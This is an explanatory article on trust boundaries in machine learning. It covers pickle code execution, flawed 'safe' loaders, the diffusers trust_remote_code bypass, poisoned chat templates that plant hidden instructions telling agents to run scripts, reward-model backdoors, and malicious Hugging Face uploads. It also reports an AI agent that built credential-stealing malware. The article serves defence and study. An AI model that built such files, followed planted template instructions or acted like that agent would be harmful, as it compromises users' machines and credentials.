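# Trust Boundaries in the Machine Learning Lifecycle: Downloaded Weights, Inference Endpoints and Automated Training

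## What a trust boundary is and where a machine learning system crosses one

A trust boundary is a line in a computer system where data, code or requests pass between parties or environments that are under different control or have different privileges. For example, a trust boundary separates a customer's web browser from a bank's server. The bank does not control the browser, so its server has to check whatever the browser sends. Security engineers draw these lines on diagrams during threat modelling, the process of working out how someone could abuse a system, preferably before it goes into use.

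Machine learning systems have many trust boundaries. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers that a training process adjusts until the model does well on a large body of examples. Few organisations build a model entirely from their own resources. They download weights that strangers have published, train on text that customers wrote, rent the computers for the training, and then let outsiders send requests to the trained model. A crossing occurs whenever data, a model or a request passes over a trust boundary in either direction.

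### The line, the points on it and the rights on either side

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a set of instructions for software engineers, defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas of a system with different levels of trust. Its examples range from the boundary between the public internet and a private network to the boundary between two processes on the same computer. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication (proof of who is calling) and authorisation (a decision about what the caller may do). Engineers may also have to validate the data that crosses it, or block that data altogether. Some requirements apply to outgoing data. A sovereign cloud, for instance, has to keep its data inside its own boundary.

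Threat modelling practitioners use the term loosely. According to Threat Modeling Connect's *What’s your definition of ‘trust boundary’?*, 72% of organisations in a 2024–2025 survey used trust boundaries, and 64% of people defined one as a grouping of things that share the same level of trust, which describes the area inside the boundary rather than the boundary itself. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, found that some of his students got stuck on the word "trust", so in Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* he uses "boundary" alone. He adds that engineers informally use "boundary" for the place on the diagram, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. A company can easily draw the boundary and write the policy without having a system to enforce it.

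The term was not settled at first. For Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Shostack searched his bookshelf and found the phrase in the 2003 edition of *Writing Secure Code* but not in the 2002 edition. He also found "privilege boundaries" in a 2004 book. "Privilege" is perhaps the more helpful word. A privilege is something one party may read, change or run, and a boundary lies between two parties whose privileges differ.

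Crispin Cowan works this out in Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling*. He starts from the principal, meaning any active component whose access differs from that of something it talks to. Programs on the Windows desktop all run under the same identity and have no protection from one another, so Cowan counts them as one principal, and no boundary runs between them however many there are. Between distinct principals he estimates the severity of a threat roughly as

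severity ≈ difference in privilege × complexity of the interface

where the difference in privilege is the total importance of everything that the victim can reach and the attacker cannot. He ranks the results in only three levels, because the estimate is no finer than that. It is still useful. A program that opens a stranger's model file under an engineer's full credentials scores high on both factors.

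An attack surface is narrower than a boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Closing an unused network port shrinks the attack surface but doesn't move the boundary.

A network perimeter, the edge of an organisation's own network, is one trust boundary among many. Securing only the perimeter works poorly for a system that involves machine learning, because much of the risky material comes in with permission. When an employee downloads a dataset, the firewall lets it through as ordinary web traffic. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues describe a general move in security away from perimeters and towards designs in which no account or machine is trusted merely because of where it is on the network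 or who owns it.

### Which way a crossing runs

Security engineers traditionally sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adapts these terms to systems built on large language models. Confidentiality means nobody sees user data, credentials or training data without authorisation. Integrity means the model's behaviour, its outputs and the logs stay correct. Availability means the service keeps working, even under floods of prompts or requests meant to run up the owner's bill. The paper's definition of confidentiality does not mention weights, which looks like an oversight. Microsoft (2026), in a post on its secure development process, calls for giving weights and training data the same protection as source code.

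An inward crossing mainly threatens integrity, because the system acts on what it receives. It loads the file, trains on the record or answers the question, and a bad input can change what it does from then on. An outward crossing mainly threatens confidentiality, because the sender cannot control a copy once somebody else has it.

This pattern has exceptions. A flood of incoming requests threatens availability. A malicious file that comes in can take over a machine and send secrets out, so a failure of integrity leads to a failure of confidentiality. A company that sends its weights to a rented machine for further training has to worry about theft while they are there and about tampering when they come back.

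### From data to weights and round again

The machine learning lifecycle begins with data collection, when someone gathers text, images or other records into a dataset. Training turns the dataset into weights, and a saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint. Training often happens in two rounds. The first produces a general model, and the second, fine-tuning, adapts that model to a task and takes less computing power.

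Packaging adds the files that make the weights usable. A configuration file records the model's structure. A tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model processes. Chat models also need a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into input text for the model. Developers often distribute models through a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. In deployment, an inference server loads the weights and handles requests at a network address called the inference endpoint. A company may then use feedback (ratings, corrections and logged conversations) in the next round of training. Every file that this process produces or uses, from the dataset to the chat template, is an artefact.

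In November 2019, a Microsoft working group extended the company's threat modelling to machine learning systems and their dependencies. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told engineers to change how they view trust boundaries and to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its provider. Security reviews now had to cover the stores that hold training data and the systems that host those stores. The reason was data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The working group considered it the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and developers depended on uncurated public datasets.

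In one of their scenarios, a company scrapes oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and changes the data. The company's network is untouched and the figures still arrive from the right address, but the model now learns whatever the attacker chose. The accompanying review questions cover whether a team trains on inputs from users, who can contribute to its datasets, and whether it could trace a bad record to where it came in and return to an earlier version of the model. Other questions cover the model's outputs, such as whether it returns raw confidence scores that an outsider could record and duplicate.

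In Shostack + Friends' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack was puzzled by the talk of change. He read the advice as a reminder to consider where training data comes from and to mark the boundaries there. To him, that meant tracking the full set of boundaries, not redefining what a boundary is. He is right about the definition, but I think the oil-futures case shows that the usual checks achieve much less for machine learning systems.

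Authenticating a provider establishes who sent the data, and checking the format establishes that the data is well formed, but tampered prices can pass both checks.

Microsoft later made a stronger claim, writing in 2026 that conventional software operates within clear trust boundaries and that AI systems "collapse" them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that these systems take in conversation and instruction as a single stream, so a stranger's text can work as a command. But the customer who types into a chatbot is still a different party from the company that runs it. The boundary keeps its place on the diagram and its policy, but loses a dependable mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart. "Collapse" is a fair description of that loss, though it misleadingly suggests that the boundary itself is gone. Microsoft's working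 advice fits the milder reading, since its *Complete AI threat modeling* has engineers document trust boundaries during design and refers them to the 2019 guidance.

### Where to draw the lines

Two stages of the lifecycle have no trust boundary between them if the same people run both on the same machine under the same account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle into eight stages and also call the stages security boundaries, but this cannot be true in every case.

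Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, give a rule for dividing the lifecycle into stages. An analyst starts a new stage when the threat actors with access, the artefacts they can reach or the access model changes in a way that materially alters the security concerns. The access model covers the type of artefact, the level of privilege available and the authentication required. The threat actors include outsiders with no legitimate access, insiders such as a compromised annotator, intermediaries who control artefacts in transit (such as the operator of a model hub or the maintainer of a software library), and end users who abuse an interface they have valid credentials to use.

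The worked example separates two kinds of fine-tuning that other frameworks merge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference-based alignment, people rank alternative responses. Typically, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and training then makes the main model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

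Both procedures change the same weights, possibly on the same machines, but different people can do damage through each. A data curator can slip malicious instructions into the pairs. A preference evaluator can do harm just by ranking the worse response higher. A reviewer who reads the training text for anything suspicious could miss these flipped rankings, since every sentence may be harmless. Whoever trains the reward model can plant a backdoor in it, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

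Batzolis and colleagues call the rule a guiding heuristic rather than a formal decision procedure, and they derived their stages from earlier literature, not from measurements. Applying the rule throughout the lifecycle gives 32 stages in four layers (data, model, distribution and application), and they concede that this much detail burdens the people who must use it. Not all of the lines they draw between stages are trust boundaries. For example, they separate running the inference server from answering requests because the artefacts and attacks differ, although end users threaten both. Such a line marks where an analyst should reconsider what could go wrong, but it is a trust boundary only if control or privilege also changes there.

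### A company with a support model

Suppose a company wants a model to answer its customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, from a model hub. It fine-tunes the model on old support tickets using rented machines and serves the result to customers. Every week, an automated retraining loop collects new conversations that customers have rated, trains the model on them and releases the updated version.

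Real companies do much the same. According to Intercom's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, the customer-service firm builds all of its current models of this type on open-weight ones, trains and hosts them in its Amazon cloud infrastructure, and de-identifies customer data before training. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the firm's assistant resolves two million queries a week. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the coding-tool maker turns user interactions into training signal and produces a new checkpoint every five hours, which is much faster than a weekly cycle.

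| Crossing | Direction | Who controls the far side | What is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files from the hub | Inward | The model's publisher and the hub's operator | Integrity of the company's machines and of the model's behaviour |
| Software libraries for training and serving | Inward | The libraries' maintainers | Integrity of the training pipeline, and any credentials it holds |
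| Support tickets into the training set | Inward | The customers who wrote them | Integrity of the fine-tuned model |
| Tickets and weights to the rented machines | Outward | The cloud provider | Confidentiality of customer data and weights |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint from the rented machines | Inward | The cloud provider | Integrity of the weights |
| Questions to the inference endpoint | Inward | Customers, or anyone with a customer's login | Availability of the service and integrity of its answers |
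| Answers from the inference endpoint | Outward | Customers, or anyone with a customer's login | Confidentiality of training data and of the model |
| Rated conversations into the weekly training | Inward | Customers | Integrity of every later model |

Customers are on the other side of the boundary in four of the eight rows. Logging in at the endpoint authorizes a customer to ask the model questions, but not to influence how it later answers everyone else. A rated conversation can still have that effect.

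### Cases that test the definition

A checkpoint that one team hands to another inside the same firm is hard to treat consistently, as one published threat model shows. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi drew the trust boundaries for a healthcare system that trains its own models on data from patients' sensors. They treated the labelled data that passes from data engineering to training as untrusted, because different teams may handle the two steps. They assumed that organisational procedures protect the checkpoint as it passes from training to tuning, so they kept that handoff inside one boundary and did not look for threats there, although they say different teams may handle those two steps as well.

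Jaal and Bahsi's better reason is that attackers are particularly interested in labelled data, since altering it poisons the model. But altering a checkpoint changes the model more directly. One of the four experts who reviewed their work raised backdoors, and Jaal and Bahsi accepted that these can target some assets in model development.

Permissions are a better guide than the organisation chart to whether the handover crosses a trust boundary. If both teams work under the same accounts and either can overwrite the other's files, they are a single principal in Cowan's sense and the handover does not cross a boundary. If the tuning team can release models to customers and the training team cannot, the handover does cross one, because whoever alters the checkpoint can affect customers he could not otherwise reach.

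A user's thumbs-up is about the simplest input that can cross a trust boundary, so the result of Cowan's formula depends on the difference in privilege. A format check can't catch a dishonest rating, because it looks the same as an honest one. If the company only counts ratings for a chart, a false click distorts the chart. But in the running example, ratings help determine which conversations the next model is trained on, and the customer wrote half of each conversation, so a false click can help put the customer's own text into the training data.

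That makes it a crossing, but it is easy to leave off a diagram. By the time training starts, the conversation sits in the company's own database, and an arrow from there to the company's own training set looks internal. The customer still chose the content, so "control" in the definition has to cover content as well as storage. Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes a sketch of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter, with no data quality process between the public and the model. Shostack doubts that the sketch accurately shows how Microsoft trained Tay, but his point is the missing process. Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can return as training data, but they divide this loop among feedback collection, data sourcing and day-to-day operations instead of giving it its own stage. A firm that assigned one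 owner to each stage could end up with nobody responsible for the loop.

Whether a model's output is safe to reuse as training data depends on what went into it, even when the company's own server produced it. An answer to a customer depends partly on the customer's message, so someone who words the message cleverly can influence the text that the company later trains on. If the company's engineers write the prompts themselves, the customer has no influence, but the publisher of the downloaded weights still does, because a bias or a hidden behaviour in those weights may show up in the generated text. Either way, the message or the weights crossed the trust boundary when they came in, and saving the output adds no new crossing.

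Some of these problems can arise without an attacker. Batzolis and colleagues treat synthetic data as a separate stage partly because of model collapse, in which models can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on model-generated text, and partly because feedback loops can amplify bias. A threat model that covers only boundary crossings would miss both. To detect them, and to trace a bad example to the customer or publisher responsible, the company needs the provenance of each generated text: which version of the model wrote it and whose message it was answering.

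## How loading a downloaded model can run someone else's code

In the running example, downloading the model from the hub only saves files to the company's disk. The danger comes when an engineer loads them. The loader is the software that reads a model file and rebuilds the model in memory, and it may run code that the publisher put in the files. That code runs with the engineer's privileges, so it can read whatever the engineer can, including passwords and access keys on the machine.

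Loading a model involves deserialisation, which means turning a stored file back into program objects. In some formats the loader only copies numbers into memory, while in others it follows instructions written by the publisher.

### How pickle works

Pickle is the standard Python module for saving objects, and PyTorch and scikit-learn, two of the most popular machine learning libraries, both use it for models. A pickle file doesn't store an object directly. It stores a list of short instructions, called opcodes, for building the object again. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe what happens when someone loads such a file:

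1. The framework's loader finds the pickle instructions inside the model file. A current PyTorch file, for example, is a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside it.
2. A small interpreter in Python runs the opcodes in order. It keeps a stack, a pile of values that each opcode can add to or take from.
3. An import opcode names a Python function or class, and the interpreter fetches it.
4. Another opcode takes that function and some arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.
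5. Other opcodes fill in the details, such as the entries of a list. At the stop opcode, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

The interpreter has to import and call code to load even a harmless model, because it rebuilds each layer of the neural network by importing the layer's class and creating an instance of it. But the file format doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. If a file names a function that runs operating-system commands, the interpreter calls it with arguments chosen by the file's publisher. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model.

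Pickle is designed to work this way, so a patch can't remove the danger without also removing some of the format's usefulness. The problem has been known since at least 2011, according to *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026).

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. Ohayon and colleagues counted files across all of Hugging Face and found that over half a year, users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors, the main alternative.

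### What safetensors and GGUF leave out

Hugging Face created safetensors to avoid this problem. A safetensors file holds tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, and no instructions for building objects. The loader also rejects a file if its declared tensors don't fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker can't append anything. However, the code for the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) has to come from somewhere else.

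People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, a single-file format that contains a header, a table of metadata, a list of the tensors, some padding and the weights, in that order. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts of the file that the header points to. GGUF has a fixed layout for data and no equivalent of pickle's instructions for importing and calling functions.

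GGUF is more permissive than safetensors in two ways, though. Its metadata includes the chat template, which is a limited program. Its loaders also ignore anything after the last tensor, so a publisher can append a complete Windows program without affecting how the model loads. The appended program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

### Settings that promise safety

Some developers have tried to make it safe to load a complete model, with its architecture and weights together. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested how well this works. Using official documentation, they classified the security of five popular frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs. They then searched for flaws in the two loaders that were advertised as secure and could restore complete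 models. They also uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, to see whether its scanners would detect them, and they surveyed practitioners.

The two loaders were Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, and the safe mode in Keras. Both use JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of pickle to describe the model. The researchers read the source code and found three flaws in each loader, all of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code.

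Four of the flaws were in how the loaders handled the JSON. A Keras file names the model's layers, and the loader looks up each name and builds the layer. At first it also accepted the names of ordinary Python functions. The developers then limited it to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers found that Keras's own functions were enough for an attack because one of them could switch safe mode off. Skops asks the user to approve unfamiliar types before loading, but in two cases the loader then used something different from what the user had approved.

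The other two flaws came from support for older formats. Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for files in its old HDF5 format but ignored it without warning. One Skops function fell back to a pickle-based loader when a file was not in the expected format, also without warning.

The maintainers fixed all six, including the HDF5 flaw, even though Google's security team had replied to the researchers' report of that flaw by saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". safe_mode had a policy, but the people who handled the vulnerability reports didn't think the mechanism was reliable enough to enforce it. The fixes also only help people who install them, and Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most of the newer releases.

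For the survey, Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. Average comfort with the Keras script rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch, comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0 when the script turned on the weights_only setting, which restricts what pickle may import.

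Some of the extra comfort is reasonable, because safe mode blocks the simplest attack. The researchers also used a small sample, recruited through social media and direct contacts. The comparison between the two unsafe scripts may be more informative. People were more comfortable with "weights_only=False" than with "safe_mode=False", even though both allow arbitrary code to run. The researchers suggest that the names of the settings may affect how people judge them.

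### Whether a format can guarantee safe loading

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format cannot guarantee secure loading. They have good evidence for this in formats that restore complete Python objects. JSON does not execute anything by itself, but if a loader calls a function named in the JSON file, the publisher has much the same power as with pickle. TensorFlow's SavedModel format has a related problem because it stores a graph of predefined operations, some of which attackers can use to read files or contact other machines when the model runs.

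The study, however, left safetensors and GGUF for future work. It also did not attack ONNX, which scikit-learn's documentation calls the "most secure solution". ONNX restricts a model to a limited set of operators. A safetensors file has nowhere to name a function, so it cannot have the JSON flaws found in Keras and Skops. Its loader could still contain a programming error, but developers could fix that without changing what the format is for.

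So the claim holds for loading a model, because a usable model needs more than its weights, and the rest often comes from the same unknown source. It is too strong for just reading a file of weights.

### Custom code and the diffusers flaws

A new kind of model may need code that the standard libraries don't have, so publishers can put Python files in the repository next to the weights. The configuration file specifies which ones the loader should use. Hugging Face's libraries run these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Once it is on, storing the weights in safetensors instead of pickle no longer keeps the publisher's code from running. PyTorch Hub goes further, since its normal loading command downloads a repository and runs the loading code in it.

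In 2026, researchers at Zafran Security found that the trust_remote_code safeguard did not always work in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* puts the library's downloads at about seven million a month. When diffusers fetched a model, it made two requests to the hub. It checked the configuration from the first request for custom code, but loaded the code later, at a different point in the program.

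This left several ways past the check. In one flaw, the loader looked by default for a file with a particular name, but the check didn't look for that file. In another, a publisher could change the configuration between the two requests. Zafran measured that gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download. The attack is therefore unreliable against any one person, but a publisher with a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it, and expect to compromise someone. One variant skipped the check for models loaded from a local copy.

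Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. This is the right repair because a check is useful only if it examines what the program goes on to use. Security engineers call a mismatch caused by timing "time of check to time of use", but a mismatch can also occur without a delay. Skops, for example, validated one part of a file and acted on another, although both parts were available from the start.

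### Templates and wrappers

Developers write chat templates in a language called Jinja, and the software that runs the model applies the template each time the user sends a message. Safetensors and PyTorch models have chat templates too, but in a separate file.

A malicious template can contain code meant to escape the template engine and run commands on the machine. Whether this works depends on the engine. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp render templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so the usual escape methods fail there.

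Chat-template poisoning uses only the template's normal ability to add text to the conversation. The user never sees this text in the chat window. It might tell the model to recommend a certain command, or tell an agent (a model that can operate other software) to download and run a script. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the original developer's copy won't reveal the attack. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the added instruction and an agent or a person then carries it out.

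Düzgün traces the idea to Pillar Security, which demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. He also cites Fogel and colleagues (2026), who measured the attack on 18 models and four inference engines. Their tests included templates that stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared and templates that hijacked an agent's use of its tools.

Developers also share wrappers, which are scripts that build the prompt and tidy up the model's answer before the user sees it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split an attack between a wrapper and its configuration file. The wrapper changes the model's answer only if both of these conditions hold:

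- a keyed hash of a marker hidden in the wrapper matches a value in the configuration file
- a hash of the wrapper's own text matches another value there

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and a keyed hash also requires a secret. The configuration file therefore contains only strings that look meaningless, and a reviewer who reads one file at a time is less likely to work out what the two files do together. Arif and colleagues tried the method on fifteen deployments.

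This attack is a narrower threat than template poisoning. The threat model assumes that the attacker can't run arbitrary code and that someone gives the running system the secret key. Anyone who can do that may well be able to change the wrapper directly. The experiment gives more reason to review wrappers and configuration files together than to expect this particular attack.

### Malicious models on the hub

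In November 2026, the security firm JFrog reported an attacker who tried several of these routes at once. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a supposed version of a Llama language model on 24 November. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of the template engine.

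JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

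The defences against the three routes are uneven. PyTorch has restricted pickle by default since version 2.6, which blocks the malicious pickle files. The transformers library renders templates in a restricted environment, which blocks the template break-out, but an inference server that renders them with plain Jinja lacks that protection. The only defence against the custom Python is the trust_remote_code setting, and a user who turns it on has no further protection from the loader.

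Two days later, on 26 November, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün, who wrote up the results, reports five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day.

One attacker, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, published two models with a Windows remote-access program hidden after the last tensor. On the day of the scan, Mir2k rewrote the models' chat templates so that the models would output a request for the user to run a command that would extract the program from the model file and start it. In the other attacker's models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

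Malspark's open-source tool, gguf-radar, detects poisoned templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files without running the model. All five finds were of this type, so the count can't be used to estimate how many repositories contain malicious pickle files, custom code, or weights with hidden behaviour. It also covers only a single day, by which time the JFrog repositories, for instance, had already gone. The scan may have missed malicious GGUF files it didn't recognise, so five is a minimum even for that format.

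The headline of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but his text notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would activate it. Even with the template, the user had to run the command.

Other counts are far higher because they measure different things. By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI had reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but "suspicious" can mean that a file uses a feature that attackers also use. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), the Milan group behind the Keras and Skops study loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files and counted only those that did something harmful when loaded. The group confirmed 23 as malicious, about one in 3,400.

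### Scanners

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Most pickle scanners check the functions a file imports against lists of safe or dangerous ones. Benign models also use some of the dangerous functions, so these scanners can flag safe files. For example, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name is useful to attackers but also appears in many ordinary training files. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%).

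Published error rates for the same tool can differ widely. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan, a scanner from Protect AI, did not clear any benign files in a collection of about 250. When the Milan group ran it on nearly the same collection, it wrongly flagged only 6.3%. A gap that large probably comes from how the teams ran the tool or what they counted as an alert, so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

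Scanners also miss attacks, and the label on the hub can hide this. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six attacks, several weeks after the flaws became public, Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops files "Safe". None of its scanners supported the format, but one returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub combined these results into a "Safe" label. The hub also labelled a harmless Keras model with a custom layer "Unsafe".

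Newer scanners have much better reported results, mostly on their developers' own test sets. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier on how often each opcode appears in a file. It cleared 96.9% of benign files from their own collection, but only 60.8% from someone else's. DITTO may do better on other people's files because it looks at what a file does, but it still needs to be tested on them.

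### Restricted loading and dynamic analysis

A restricted loader stops loading a pickle file if the file refers to a function that isn't on the loader's list of allowed functions. PyTorch's weights_only setting uses one short list for every model. PickleBall, a research system presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, creates a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code, so it can allow the functions that library's models need.

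Dynamic analysis means running the model and watching what it does to the computer. The Milan group's tool, RE-MOAT, records the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Models in the same framework behave very similarly while they load, so the researchers could list the expected actions and treat anything else as suspicious. They built the lists, which have between 4 and 21 entries each, from 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face.

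Digregorio and colleagues compared these defences on 334 pickle-based models. They labelled 21 of the models differently from earlier researchers, so they reported the results under both sets of labels.

| Tool | Method | Earlier labels: benign models flagged or blocked (of 254) | Earlier labels: malicious models missed (of 80) | New labels: benign models flagged or blocked (of 275) | New labels: malicious models missed (of 59) |
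|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans for known signs of an attack | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Fickling | Checks imports against a list of safe ones | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights_only | Restricted loader, one list for all models | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, a list for each library | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model and looks for certain suspicious actions | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |
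| RE-MOAT | Runs the model and looks for any unexpected action | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels. Of the 21 disputed models, 18 only print a message when they load. The researchers correctly argue that this doesn't harm the computer, but a company might still want to know that a publisher had been experimenting with code in a model file.

The restricted loaders missed no malicious models, but they also blocked between a fifth and two fifths of the benign ones. PickleBall did especially badly on YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, failing to load 36 of 51, according to Qin and colleagues. Blocking a model is safe only until an engineer who still needs it turns the restriction off.

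RE-MOAT avoids most of this inconvenience, and it detected all 31 demonstration attacks the researchers gave it, including some that run only when the model answers a question. On the 77,974 files from the hub, all 23 of its alarms were correct, but nobody knows how many malicious files it missed. The researchers also had to exclude more than 10,000 files because software those files needed was missing. RE-MOAT does nothing to stop a malicious model from hiding its attack when it detects monitoring, though the researchers knew of no models that do this yet.

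### Loading in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what code can read, change or contact. Unlike the other defences, it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious model. In Cowan's formula from the previous section, safetensors and restricted loaders make the interface simpler, while a sandbox reduces the difference in privilege. If the machine that loads the model has no credentials and no network connection, malicious code has little to steal and no way to send it out.

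In the JFrog case, the malicious code searched the settings of running programs, where companies often keep passwords, and looked for the token that gives a program access to the company's server cluster. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data through. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let these machines download from Hugging Face but not write to it. Downloading the files on one machine and loading them on another with no network connection is safer still.

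The company can also use a sandbox to convert pickle files to safetensors. An engineer loads the pickle file there once, saves the weights in the new format, and copies only the new file out. Malicious code could have altered the weights during the conversion, but it can't put a command into the safetensors file. The engineer still has to get the architecture code from a source the company trusts and read the chat template before using it.

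The template needs to be read because it can change the model's answers, which leave the sandbox. If the company deploys the model with a poisoned template, the model may tell customers to run a command on their own computers.

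## What names, hashes and signatures prove about a downloaded model

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad model whoever published it. The company in the running example would still rather download the right model in the first place, and it has four separate questions about the files it gets from the hub:

- Is this the file the company asked for?
- Who published it?
- How did they make it?
- Is it safe to use?

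These questions are easy to confuse. A valid signature, for example, helps to establish who published a file, but a harmful file can also have a valid signature.

### Names and popularity

A model's name on Hugging Face combines the name of the account that published it with the name of the model itself. In April 2026, OpenAI released openai/privacy-filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository with no connection to OpenAI, was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

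The security firm HiddenLayer found the fake repository and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. Users who followed it started the malware themselves, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in any loader.

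The script first printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum, but the function fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems it failed silently.

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated. The published evidence is stronger for the likes, since 657 of the 667 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, one of them being a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of real victims is unknown. Popularity is weak evidence of a model's origin because an attacker can easily fake it, and even genuine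 users may have chosen the model because of its download count.

HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which means registering a name that people will confuse with a genuine one. Typosquatters often misspell the genuine name, but this one kept the model's exact name and changed the account. People could have spotted the fake if they knew that OpenAI publishes as "openai" and read the name carefully, but probably not if they searched for "privacy filter" and took the most popular result. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, some of them named after DeepSeek and Qwen models.

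### Account names that change hands

Checking a model's name carefully won't reveal that the account has a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can upload a different model under the old name, and any software that still requests that name will download it.

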